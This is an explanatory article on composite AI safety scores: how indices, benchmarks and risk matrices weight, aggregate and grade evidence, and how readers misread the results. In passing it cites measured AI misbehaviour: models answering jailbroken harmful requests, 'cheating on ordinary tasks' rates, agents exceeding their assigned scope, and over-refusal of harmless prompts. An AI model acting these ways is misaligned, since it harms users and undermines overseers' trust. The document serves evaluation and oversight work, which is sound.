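# Composite AI Safety Scores and What Decision-Makers Learn from Them

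## What composite AI safety scores are and who reads them

A composite AI safety score is a single number, letter or colour that summarises many separate tests and judgements about an AI company, an AI model or a particular use of AI. Research institutes, industry bodies and companies' own risk departments produce these scores, mainly for executives, directors, investors and officials who have to make decisions about AI without testing it themselves. The format is familiar from school reports and credit ratings.

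### The parts of a score

In a hypothetical example, an analyst wants to rate a company called Northway. Northway's model refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests when users ask plainly, but only 48 of 100 when they use a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass the model's safeguards. The analyst also reads Northway's whistleblowing policy and its incident reports and gives each 90 out of 100.

Each of those four results is an *indicator*, a single measured or judged item used in the score. The analyst averages the two test results into a *domain score* of 70 for model behaviour, and the two judgements into a domain score of 90 for governance. She thinks behaviour matters more, so she gives it a *weight* of 0.6 and governance a weight of 0.4. The *composite score* is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78. The formula, here a weighted arithmetic mean, is the *aggregation rule*. If she gives a B to scores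 from 70 to 79, that range is a *grade band*, and Northway gets a B.

The jailbreak result carries half the weight of its domain, or 0.3 of the total, so a fix that raised it from 48 to 68 would lift the composite by six points. A rival that scored 78 on all four indicators would get the same composite and the same B as Northway, even though Northway's model can be jailbroken about half the time and the rival's much less often. Averaging lets Northway's good governance make up for its weak safeguards, an effect called *compensation*. If the analyst had used the lowest indicator as the composite, Northway would have scored 48.

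### Scores now in use

Composite AI safety scores differ most in what they rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates company practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each domain, each weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where 4.0 is an A, and Mistral scored lowest with 0.33 (an F). Anthropic's grades varied by domain, with a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that could match or exceed human capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)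 rates only the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. It scores 12 providers in percentages, and the median for risk governance is 20%.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring method. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores a model's responses rather than its developer's governance. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, spread over 12 categories of hazard. Each system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based mostly on how often its responses break the rules compared with a reference system.

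RiskRubric is for corporate buyers and security teams. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud and AI security, describes it in the *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) as a report card for publicly available models. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a one-page report card with a grade from A to F, based on six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a second version that drops the reputation pillar because it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Its replacement, "excessive agency", checks whether a system stays within its assigned scope. The new version also covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools.

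*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents another score, EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index. Its categories are the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks into these categories, tested 18 models on 1,188 items, and placed the results in fifteen grade bands, from F- to A+.

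Some scores are read only inside the company that makes them. Many firms keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong. Staff estimate each hazard's likelihood and impact and multiply the two. They often then place the hazard in a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood by impact with a score or colour in each cell. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes doing this for 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities. Failures to hand a problem from an AI system to a human, for example, get a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3. After adjustments for the setting in which the system runs, the result is 0.543 on a scale from 0 to 1.

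An organization can publish test results without combining them into a composite score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists each model's results separately for each benchmark, and its front page shows no overall grade. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the first three figures are 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks (lower is better). Readers who want a single verdict on the model have to combine the figures themselves.

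### Who reads them, and for what

News coverage is the best-documented way these scores reach readers. The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that featured its Winter 2025 edition. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) presented that edition to Fortune's business readers as an unflattering report card for companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the summer edition and cautioned that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and what companies disclose.

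Makers of scores mention buying more than any other use. MLCommons names purchasers among those it wants to inform, and Catteddu writes that RiskRubric grades have proved useful in procurement, deployment and governance, though he is the Cloud Security Alliance's chief technology officer and gives no case or figure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the institute's grades do not certify how safely a given model performs in production, which buyers could easily miss. The grades are therefore better for judging a vendor's governance than for choosing between products. For deployment, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that security teams check a model against minimum thresholds and add monitoring where its transparency score is low, but this advice is not evidence that anyone follows it.

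Boards and investors have reason to want such information. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual filings by August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. SHARE, a Canadian investor organisation, names Accenture, Meta and Microsoft among companies that have given a board committee oversight of AI. But concern about AI risk does not show that they read composite scores, and the investors who pressed Alphabet in 2026 used other material. According to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026), one shareholder proposal cited a single indicator, research in which Google's AI search summaries spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that a second group wanted a full report on how gaps in governance could let Google's products facilitate surveillance and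 censorship.

Officials are also intended readers. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments, and to put reputational pressure on companies. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law does not settle which technical tests count as meaningful evidence. Their dashboard could help an official look through the candidate tests, though they say it certifies neither safety nor compliance.

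All this documents who should read the scores, in their makers' view, much better than it documents anybody deciding by them.

### The case for a summary and the risk in it

The Future of Life Institute's full report runs past 120 pages, and the institute also issues a two-page version. Few directors will read the full report before a board meeting, and many readers would struggle to understand it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to putting responsible-AI measures into practice, while 48% named budgets.

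But a summary can also mislead. A purchasing manager who mistakes a company's C+ for a test result on its chatbot may skip a test she would otherwise have ordered, and she would then have been better off without the grade. Whether a score helps overall depends on how many people would have read the detail without it, and on how often it leads readers to a choice that the detail would not have supported.

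*Accurate understanding* of a score means knowing what it measures, how large the differences between scores are, how uncertain it is and what it leaves out, well enough to make the same decision one would make after studying the detail. A director does not need to remember 37 indicators to meet this standard.

Readers can easily misunderstand what a score measures because different scores have similar labels. The institute and EuroSafeAI cover the same nine companies, and both publish letter grades under a heading about safety or risk.

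| Company | Future of Life Institute: company practices | Emmerson and colleagues: model behaviour on systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ (73.5) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B (67.5) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (50.9) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ (33.9) |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C+ (59.3) |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | C (48.3) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | C+ (59.6) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (31.6) |
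| Mistral | F (0.33) | F+ (17.9) |

Five of the nine companies hold the same rank in both columns, but xAI ranks seventh for its practices and third for how its models behave. Both grades can be right, because the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a model can still refuse many dangerous requests without one. The practices column is more useful for choosing a long-term supplier, and the behavior column for choosing a model to use next month.

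Letter grades can hide or exaggerate differences between scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both get a C in the institute's index with scores 0.27 points apart, while a smaller gap of 0.23 points separates Z.ai's D- from xAI's F. Raw scores can also be hard to interpret. On HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety benchmarks, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI suspects that the tests are too coarse to separate them. Yet if such a score were a plain pass rate, a model at 0.90 would fail five times as often as one at 0.98. Readers need to know which interpretation applies, and they can't tell from the score alone.

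Uncertainty is even harder to see. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba, a gap that surely means nothing. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the panel agreed. RiskRubric's new version is to include a confidence index, which according to Catteddu reflects how many separate testing engines contributed to a score. The index therefore measures the amount of evidence, and several engines with the same blind spot would still raise it.

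Each exchange in AILuminate's main safety test is one prompt and one reply, so MLCommons excludes hazards that appear only in longer conversations. MLCommons tests jailbreaks separately, and Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored lower on that test, some by a full grade or more. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to take official company statements as true.

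### Feeling informed, answering correctly, deciding better

A score can make readers feel informed, enable them to answer questions about it correctly, or improve their decisions. Studies often measure one of these effects and discuss it as though it were another, but each can occur without the others. One buyer may be confident about what a B grade means and be wrong. Another may explain the grade correctly and then buy based on price. A third may choose well by following a company rule to reject anything below a B, without knowing what went into the grade.

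*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) has the clearest evidence from AI that people's beliefs about a system can change without a matching change in behaviour. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, some with no label and others with one of three warnings. The two warnings that mentioned flattery slightly lowered moral trust in the system (by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations) but had limited effect on how far people took its advice. The experiment tested warning labels rather than scores, and its participants were not executives weighing a purchase, so it supports only a caution that a shift in what readers think of an AI system is weak evidence of a shift in what they do.

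Searches of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that gave executives, directors or officials a composite AI safety score and checked what they understood or chose, though the searches may have missed a study in a management journal. The closest studies had other participants and mostly asked for opinions. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 volunteers about their dashboard and recorded only how well the volunteers felt they understood it. *RiskRAG* (2025) had people who use AI at work compare a new kind of risk report with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models. They rated the new report easier to understand, at 4.17 against 3.75. For *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people with hands-on AI experience drew diagrams of how they assess risk, before and after using a tool that recommends past incidents. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) used interviews about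 whether labels would create trust in AI and who should certify them. None of these studies shows whether directors make better decisions with a composite score than without one.

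## How safety evidence becomes a number and then a grade

Statisticians developed the method behind composite scores mainly to compare countries, well before anyone graded AI companies. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes ten steps, from developing a theory of what the score should measure to presenting the results. Five decisions in this process affect an AI safety grade most: which indicators to include, how to put them on one scale, how much weight to give each, which formula to combine them with, and where to set the cutoffs between grades.

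According to the OECD, building a composite score depends more on "the craftsmanship of the modeller" than on universal scientific rules, and the score must be justified by how well it suits its purpose and whether peers accept it. Two competent teams can therefore start from the same evidence about an AI company and publish different grades without either having made a mistake.

### Choosing the indicators

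The OECD advises people who build composite scores to choose indicators that are sound, measurable and relevant, and to check how they relate to one another. If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, the score counts it twice.

How a builder groups indicators also affects how much each one counts. The Future of Life Institute divides its 37 indicators into six domains, with ten for information sharing, nine for current harms, six for risk assessment, and four each for safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so an indicator in a small domain tends to count for more. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, a governance indicator would carry 4.2% of the total and an information-sharing indicator 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Together they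 would carry an eighth of the total, four and a half times as much as the indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests for abilities such as cyberattack or autonomous replication. Nobody at the institute argues for that ratio, which follows from the grouping.

Builders also tend to choose what they can observe. The institute looked for practices where public evidence could distinguish the companies, and it acknowledges that this may undervalue safety culture. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a different gap in MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, whose prompts do not represent expert attackers. It reports that an expert who adapted their methods to one model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. The OECD warns that a composite can lead to bad policy when its builders ignore what is hard to measure.

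Statisticians usually fill gaps in evidence with estimates, which they call imputation. The institute let its reviewers decide how to treat missing evidence, and they did not all treat it the same way. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported a case of retaliation against a whistleblower. All three companies got an F in that domain, so missing evidence mostly counted as failure. That seems fair if the score measures openness, but it is harder to defend if readers take the score to measure safety.

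### Putting the indicators on one scale

Indicators come in different units: a percentage of refused prompts, a yes or no on whether a company signed a code, a panel's opinion of a policy. *Normalisation* converts them to a common scale so that a formula can combine them. Three common methods are:

- Min-max scaling: (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100, which gives the worst performer 0 and the best 100.
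- Standardisation: (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation, which shows how far a result lies from the average of the group.
- Distance to a reference: x ÷ x_ref, which expresses a result as a multiple of some benchmark performer's.

The choice of scaling method can matter more than the weights. Suppose an analyst multiplies HELM Safety scores, most of which lie between 0.90 and 0.98, by 100 and gives them half the weight in her composite. For two models in that range, HELM Safety can then add at most four points to the difference between their composite scores. If she instead uses min-max scaling, and 0.90 and 0.98 are the lowest and highest scores in her sample, it can add up to 50 points with the same weight. Min-max scaling also makes every model's score depend on the best and worst scores in the sample, which is one reason to examine extreme values first, as the OECD recommends.

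The Future of Life Institute normalises evidence through its reviewers' judgement. They read the evidence for a domain and choose a letter grade, which the institute converts to a number on the American grade-point scale: 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. Most steps on this scale are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7. A reviewer's choice between those two grades therefore changes the average about twice as much as a choice between a B and a B-.

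### Weights and aggregation rules

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the normalised scores and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. The three basic aggregation rules are:

- Weighted arithmetic mean: A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Weighted geometric mean: G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- Minimum: M = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The hypothetical Northway has indicator scores of 92, 48, 90 and 90. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, its arithmetic mean is 78, its geometric mean is 75 and its minimum is 48. The rival with 78 on every indicator gets 78 under all three rules. High scores fully offset low ones in the arithmetic mean, partly offset them in the geometric mean, and don't offset them at all in the minimum.

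The weights in an arithmetic mean set a rate of exchange between domains, although people often read them as statements of importance. At Northway, one point of behaviour is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 points of governance. Its behaviour score could fall from 70 to 64, and the composite would stay at 78 if governance rose from 90 to 99. If an analyst would object to that trade, she has chosen the wrong weights, even if "60% behaviour" sounded sensible. Because the rate is in points, rescaling either domain also changes the real trade-off.

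In a geometric mean, the exchange rate also depends on the company's current scores. One point of x₁ is worth roughly (w₁ ÷ w₂) × (x₂ ÷ x₁) points of x₂. At Northway's domain scores of 70 for behaviour and 90 for governance, a point of behaviour is worth about 1.9 points of governance, and if behaviour fell to 35 it would be worth nearly 3.9. The worse the model behaves, the more governance points it takes to offset each further point of behaviour lost. When the score is the minimum, no exchange is possible, because improving anything except the weakest part leaves the score unchanged.

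That makes the minimum attractive for safety, where a single weakness can cause serious harm, but it discards nearly all the evidence and bases the whole score on one result that may be a measurement error. The score also depends on the level at which the analyst takes the minimum. The lower of Northway's two *domain* scores is 70, because the behaviour domain score already averages the 48 with higher results. The OECD asks builders to decide whether high results really do offset low ones in what they are measuring, and to correct for compensation if they don't.

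### Recomputing a published index

The Future of Life Institute calculated the overall score in its Summer 2026 index by averaging the reviewers' letter grades within each domain, then averaging the six domain scores with equal weight. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so the same indicator can affect one company's grade and hardly affect another's. The institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed military use of AI only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships.

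Anthropic's six published domain grades are C+ (2.3) for risk assessment, B- (2.7) for current harms, B- (2.7) for safety frameworks, D+ (1.3) for existential safety, B (3.0) for governance and B+ (3.3) for information sharing. Their arithmetic mean is 2.55, their geometric mean (the sixth root of their product) is about 2.45, and their minimum is 1.3. If existential safety carried half the weight and the other five domains a tenth each, the score would be 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 14.0 = 2.05.

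The same sums for four other companies:

| Company | Published score | Mean of the letters | Geometric mean | Minimum | Existential safety at half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

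The published scores are higher than the means of the letters because the institute averages the domain scores before it turns them into letters. Each letter marks the bottom of a band, so replacing a score with its letter rounds it down. A domain score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, for example, appears as a C+. Based on its letters alone, Anthropic's mean could be anywhere from 2.55 to 2.90, a range that includes its published score of 2.66. Rounding can also change the ranking. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.88 to 0.87 in the published scores, but averaging the letters would put Alibaba ahead by 0.68 to 0.57.

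The geometric mean can't separate companies at the bottom of the scale, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Six of the nine companies have an F in existential safety, so all six score zero. Meta, with a C- and three D+ grades, ties with Mistral, which failed five of the six domains. This happens partly because an F is conventionally worth exactly 0, although a panel's average can be slightly above zero and still appear as an F. If Meta's unpublished existential safety score were 0.1, its geometric mean would be 0.80 instead of 0. A builder who wants to use the geometric mean with school grades needs a different number for an F, and the results will depend heavily on which number she picks. She may prefer to keep the zero if she thinks a company with no credible plan for controlling very powerful AI deserves no credit for its disclosures. A buyer comparing suppliers, though, will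 usually want to tell Meta and Mistral apart.

With equal weights, a gain of one grade point in information sharing offsets a loss of one grade point in existential safety. A company could fall from D+ to F on existential safety and restore its overall score by rising from C to B+ on information sharing. If existential safety made up half of the overall score, the company would need five times as much improvement in information sharing, which is more than the grading scale allows.

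Compensation on this scale happens in practice. Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 in the Winter 2025 edition to 2.66 in the summer one. In the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published for the two editions, the company's risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four domains each rose by one step. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03, with two domains up, three down and one unchanged. A director who follows only the overall scores would conclude that little had changed at either company.

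### Average and worst case

Builders also have to combine scores within a test, because a model can answer the same request differently when the wording changes. EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index shows how much the aggregation rule matters. Emmerson and colleagues leave each benchmark item's original wording out of the score, since a model may have seen it in training. They score the model on four kinds of altered prompt, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking whether it is sure, and on an invented work scenario with documents and a conversation history. One rule averages these scores, giving the scenario as much weight as the four altered prompts combined. *Worst-case aggregation* instead takes each item's lowest score under any of these conditions and averages those across items.

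Suppose two models each face five harmful requests, each worded five ways, and each model gives a harmful answer in five of the 25 trials. The first model fails on every version of one request and on no others, while the second fails on one version of every request. Both average 80 out of 100. If each request is scored by its worst answer, the first model still gets 80 but the second gets 0, because a persistent user could get a harmful answer to any of the requests by rephrasing it.

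Emmerson and colleagues report both figures for 18 models:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 85.64 | 68.49 | 17.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | 18.35 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.52 | 65.94 | 17.58 |
| GLM 5 | 82.91 | 61.42 | 21.49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.31 | 61.89 | 19.42 |
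| GLM 5.2 | 79.72 | 57.95 | 21.77 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77.41 | 59.29 | 18.12 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.74 | 53.27 | 20.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.29 | 33.83 | 30.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.66 | 32.59 | 28.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.25 | 30.79 | 29.46 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 47.97 | 20.52 | 27.45 |
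| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

Every model's score falls by 14 to 37 points, but no model moves more than two places in the ranking. The choice of rule therefore matters little to a buyer who only wants to know which of two models ranks higher, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a model is good enough.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are the exception that justifies publishing both the average and worst-case columns, because their averages differ by 0.07 points and their worst cases by more than 14. Llama's weak answers seem to be scattered over many requests, while more of Gemma's fall on the same ones. Gemma also has a weakness that neither total shows. It scores 78.5 on the altered prompts but only 66.2 on the work scenarios, while Llama scores about 72 on both. A company worried about users who keep rephrasing would prefer Gemma, but one that plans to run the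 model as an agent has some reason to hesitate.

Worst-case scores are comparable only if the models faced the same number of variations, because the lowest of ten results is usually lower than the lowest of five. Errors also tend to bias these scores downward, since a faulty prompt or a harsh judge can reduce an item's lowest score, but a lenient judge can rarely raise it. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater check 96 altered items without telling the rater how they were produced. The rater found that 83% still tested the original harm; the figure for manipulation items was 67%. Some of the 14-to-37-point difference may therefore come from faulty rewrites rather than unsafe model behavior.

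EuroSafeAI's dashboard also lets users count a model's capability against it, on the reasoning that a harmful answer from a stronger model can do more damage. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight that the user sets with a slider. The ranking depends only on behaviour when w = 0 and only on capability when w = 1, in which case the least capable model ranks first however it behaves.

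A strong, well-behaved model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak, less careful one s = 60 and c = 20. The strong model leads by 80 to 60 at w = 0, but the weak model leads by 69 to 57 at w = 0.5. Their scores are equal at a w of about 0.29. Like the likelihood-times-impact scores in risk registers, the formula multiplies a tendency by a measure of potential damage. No experiment can show which w is right, because w is a judgement about how much safer behaviour a user wants in return for extra capability. Letting users set w with the slider at least makes that judgement visible.

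### Turning the number into a grade

Converting scores to letter grades discards more information. The Future of Life Institute gives each company the highest grade whose minimum score it meets. A C+ begins at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 misses a B- by 0.04. Between editions, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and its grade stayed at C.

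A few individual judgments can account for gaps this small. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, each company's score would rest on 42 letter grades, and changing one of them by a single step, anywhere above D-, would shift the total by less than 0.01. About three such changes would restore OpenAI's C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but calls the same 2.28 a C+ in one paragraph of the results. Letter grades can also hide a lead. The institute reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but all three top companies have a C+ in that domain.

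Rounding to the nearest letter instead of down would be just as easy to defend, and it would change six of the nine overall grades without changing any of the scores. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still fail, so the institute's finding that three companies received failing grades, one each from the US, China and Europe, would no longer hold.

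EuroSafeAI's published scores and letters fit fifteen equal bands, each about 6.7 points wide. In those bands, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B would both get a B for their average scores, but for their worst-case scores Gemma would get a C and Llama a D+. The dashboard's overview gives Anthropic 73.5, a B+. This appears to be a worst-case score, because Anthropic's two models average 88 and 90, which would earn an A. Readers who compare that B+ with the institute's C+ are comparing an average of lowest results with an average of opinions, and the two grades also cover different subjects.

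Both of these scales are absolute: if every company improved, every grade could rise. AILuminate grades mostly on a curve. Ghosh and colleagues first compute the percentage of a system's responses that break the benchmark's rules, S = unsafe responses ÷ all responses × 100%, and then divide it by the same percentage for a reference system, S* = S ÷ S_ref. The grades follow from these two numbers:

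| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S at or below 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* at or below 0.5 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

"Good" therefore covers a threefold range. If the reference system breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, a system that breaks them on 130 of the 12,000 official prompts gets a Good, and so does one that breaks them on 350. The overall grade also counts every violation equally, so unqualified financial advice counts as much as help with a weapon. Readers can see which kind of violation occurred only by checking the separate grades for each hazard.

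Ghosh and colleagues base the reference on the two safest "accessible" systems and use the worse score of the two, so at least two such systems always earn a Good or better. In 2025, "accessible" meant models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. The researchers expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard. If a later reference broke the rules only 1% of the time, a system at 1.6% would drop from Good to Fair without having changed.

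Dividing by a reference cancels much of the error made by the AI models that judge the responses, but not all of it, because these models tend to call responses unsafe too often for both the system and the reference. Suppose the reference has a true rate of 1% and a system has a true rate of 1.8%, which should be graded Fair. If the judges wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, they will measure about 2% and 2.8%, and the ratio will fall from 1.8 to 1.4, which is graded Good. False alarms of this kind pull every system towards the middle grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades.

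They also intend the single grade to help people without technical training make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. A relative grade is poorly suited to such decisions. MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, explains that a grade of Good means a system is no riskier than the reference models, "not that it is risk free". A hospital and a games studio could reasonably reach opposite decisions about a system with that grade.

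The thresholds are still current, but the reference behind them has changed. MLCommons lists the safety benchmark as version 1.0 with the same five grades. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thresholds but evaluates responses against version 1.4 of the assessment standard. Its reference is the second-best system in an accessible group that includes models of up to about 31 billion parameters. A Good grade from 2025 therefore has the same definition as one from late 2026 but is measured against a different reference. The public results page for version 1.0 lists models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't help someone choosing among current models.

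### Testing how much the choices matter

*Sensitivity analysis* is the standard remedy for so many debatable choices. The builder varies them one at a time or together, recomputes the score and reports what changes. The OECD recommends varying the choice of indicators, the normalisation, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the aggregation rule.

Anyone can run part of such an analysis on the Future of Life Institute's published figures. Existential safety is the obvious domain to reweight, since the institute itself notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Three defensible weighting schemes give Anthropic three different grades. With equal weights, its score is 2.66, a C+. Without existential safety, it would lie between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-. With half the weight on existential safety, the published total and letter grades together imply a score between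 2.12 and 2.28, a C. That range is higher than the 2.05 from the letters alone because it accounts for the decimals that the letters omit.

The order at the top is much more stable, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keeping their places under all three schemes. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so if those five were weighted equally, OpenAI could overtake it in a weighted arithmetic mean only if risk assessment carried more than half the total weight. A director can therefore be more confident in Anthropic's first place in this index than in its C+, though a different index might not rank it first.

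Comparisons over time are less reliable. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on current harms, and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, with two leaving and one joining. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which could reflect a change in the company, the indicators or the reviewers.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of capability rather than safety, shows that makers of AI benchmarks can do better than this. It tests how well 26 models handle very long texts. It combines scores for three categories with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of parts by the sum of their reciprocals and penalises a weak part even more than a geometric mean does. (For Anthropic's six letter grades it would give 2.32.) It also carries the statistical uncertainty of each test through to the final score, giving 95% confidence intervals that typically span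 one or two points out of 100. The paper also checks that the ranking holds up under other aggregation rules.

When Huang and colleagues left out any one of the seven abilities they had tested at several lengths, the ranking barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The most surprising result came when they extended the longest texts from 128,000 to a million tokens, the units in which models read text. Seven models moved by two places or more, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. A similar check on the Future of Life Institute's index would show how far the totals depend on who sat on the panel, but it would need the individual reviewers' grades, which the institute keeps confidential.

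## Whether AI safety evidence supports a single number

An analyst can average any set of numbers, even unrelated ones, so a careful formula does not guarantee a meaningful score.

The simplest justification for a single number is that the results it combines are correlated. A school can turn twenty arithmetic questions into one mark because pupils who do well on some of them tend to do well on the rest. If AI safety tests were correlated in this way, a model's composite score would predict its result on each test, and the choice of tests would hardly matter.

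A composite score whose components don't move together can still be useful if people agree on its purpose. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which often move in different directions. Because its purpose is to track what households pay, each item is weighted by its share of household spending. A hospital could build a chatbot score in the same way if its managers agreed how many wrongly refused patient questions they would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. Public AI safety scores are meant for buyers, investors and officials, who don't share a purpose that could determine the weights. The case for a general-purpose score therefore depends mostly on whether its components move together, which several research teams tested in 2026.

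### Testing whether the parts move together

The largest of these tests is in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two senior authors from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 prompts. Five of the benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The other two cover truthfulness and harm that depends on context.

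Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. The probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then asked how many underlying factors they needed to reproduce the correlations between the eight sets of abilities. They did this for the 134 models that had a valid score on every prompt.

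One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They say they can't clearly decide between two and three factors. One of their statistical checks supported two, and none supported a single factor.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89, so a composite that includes both counts nearly the same thing twice. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

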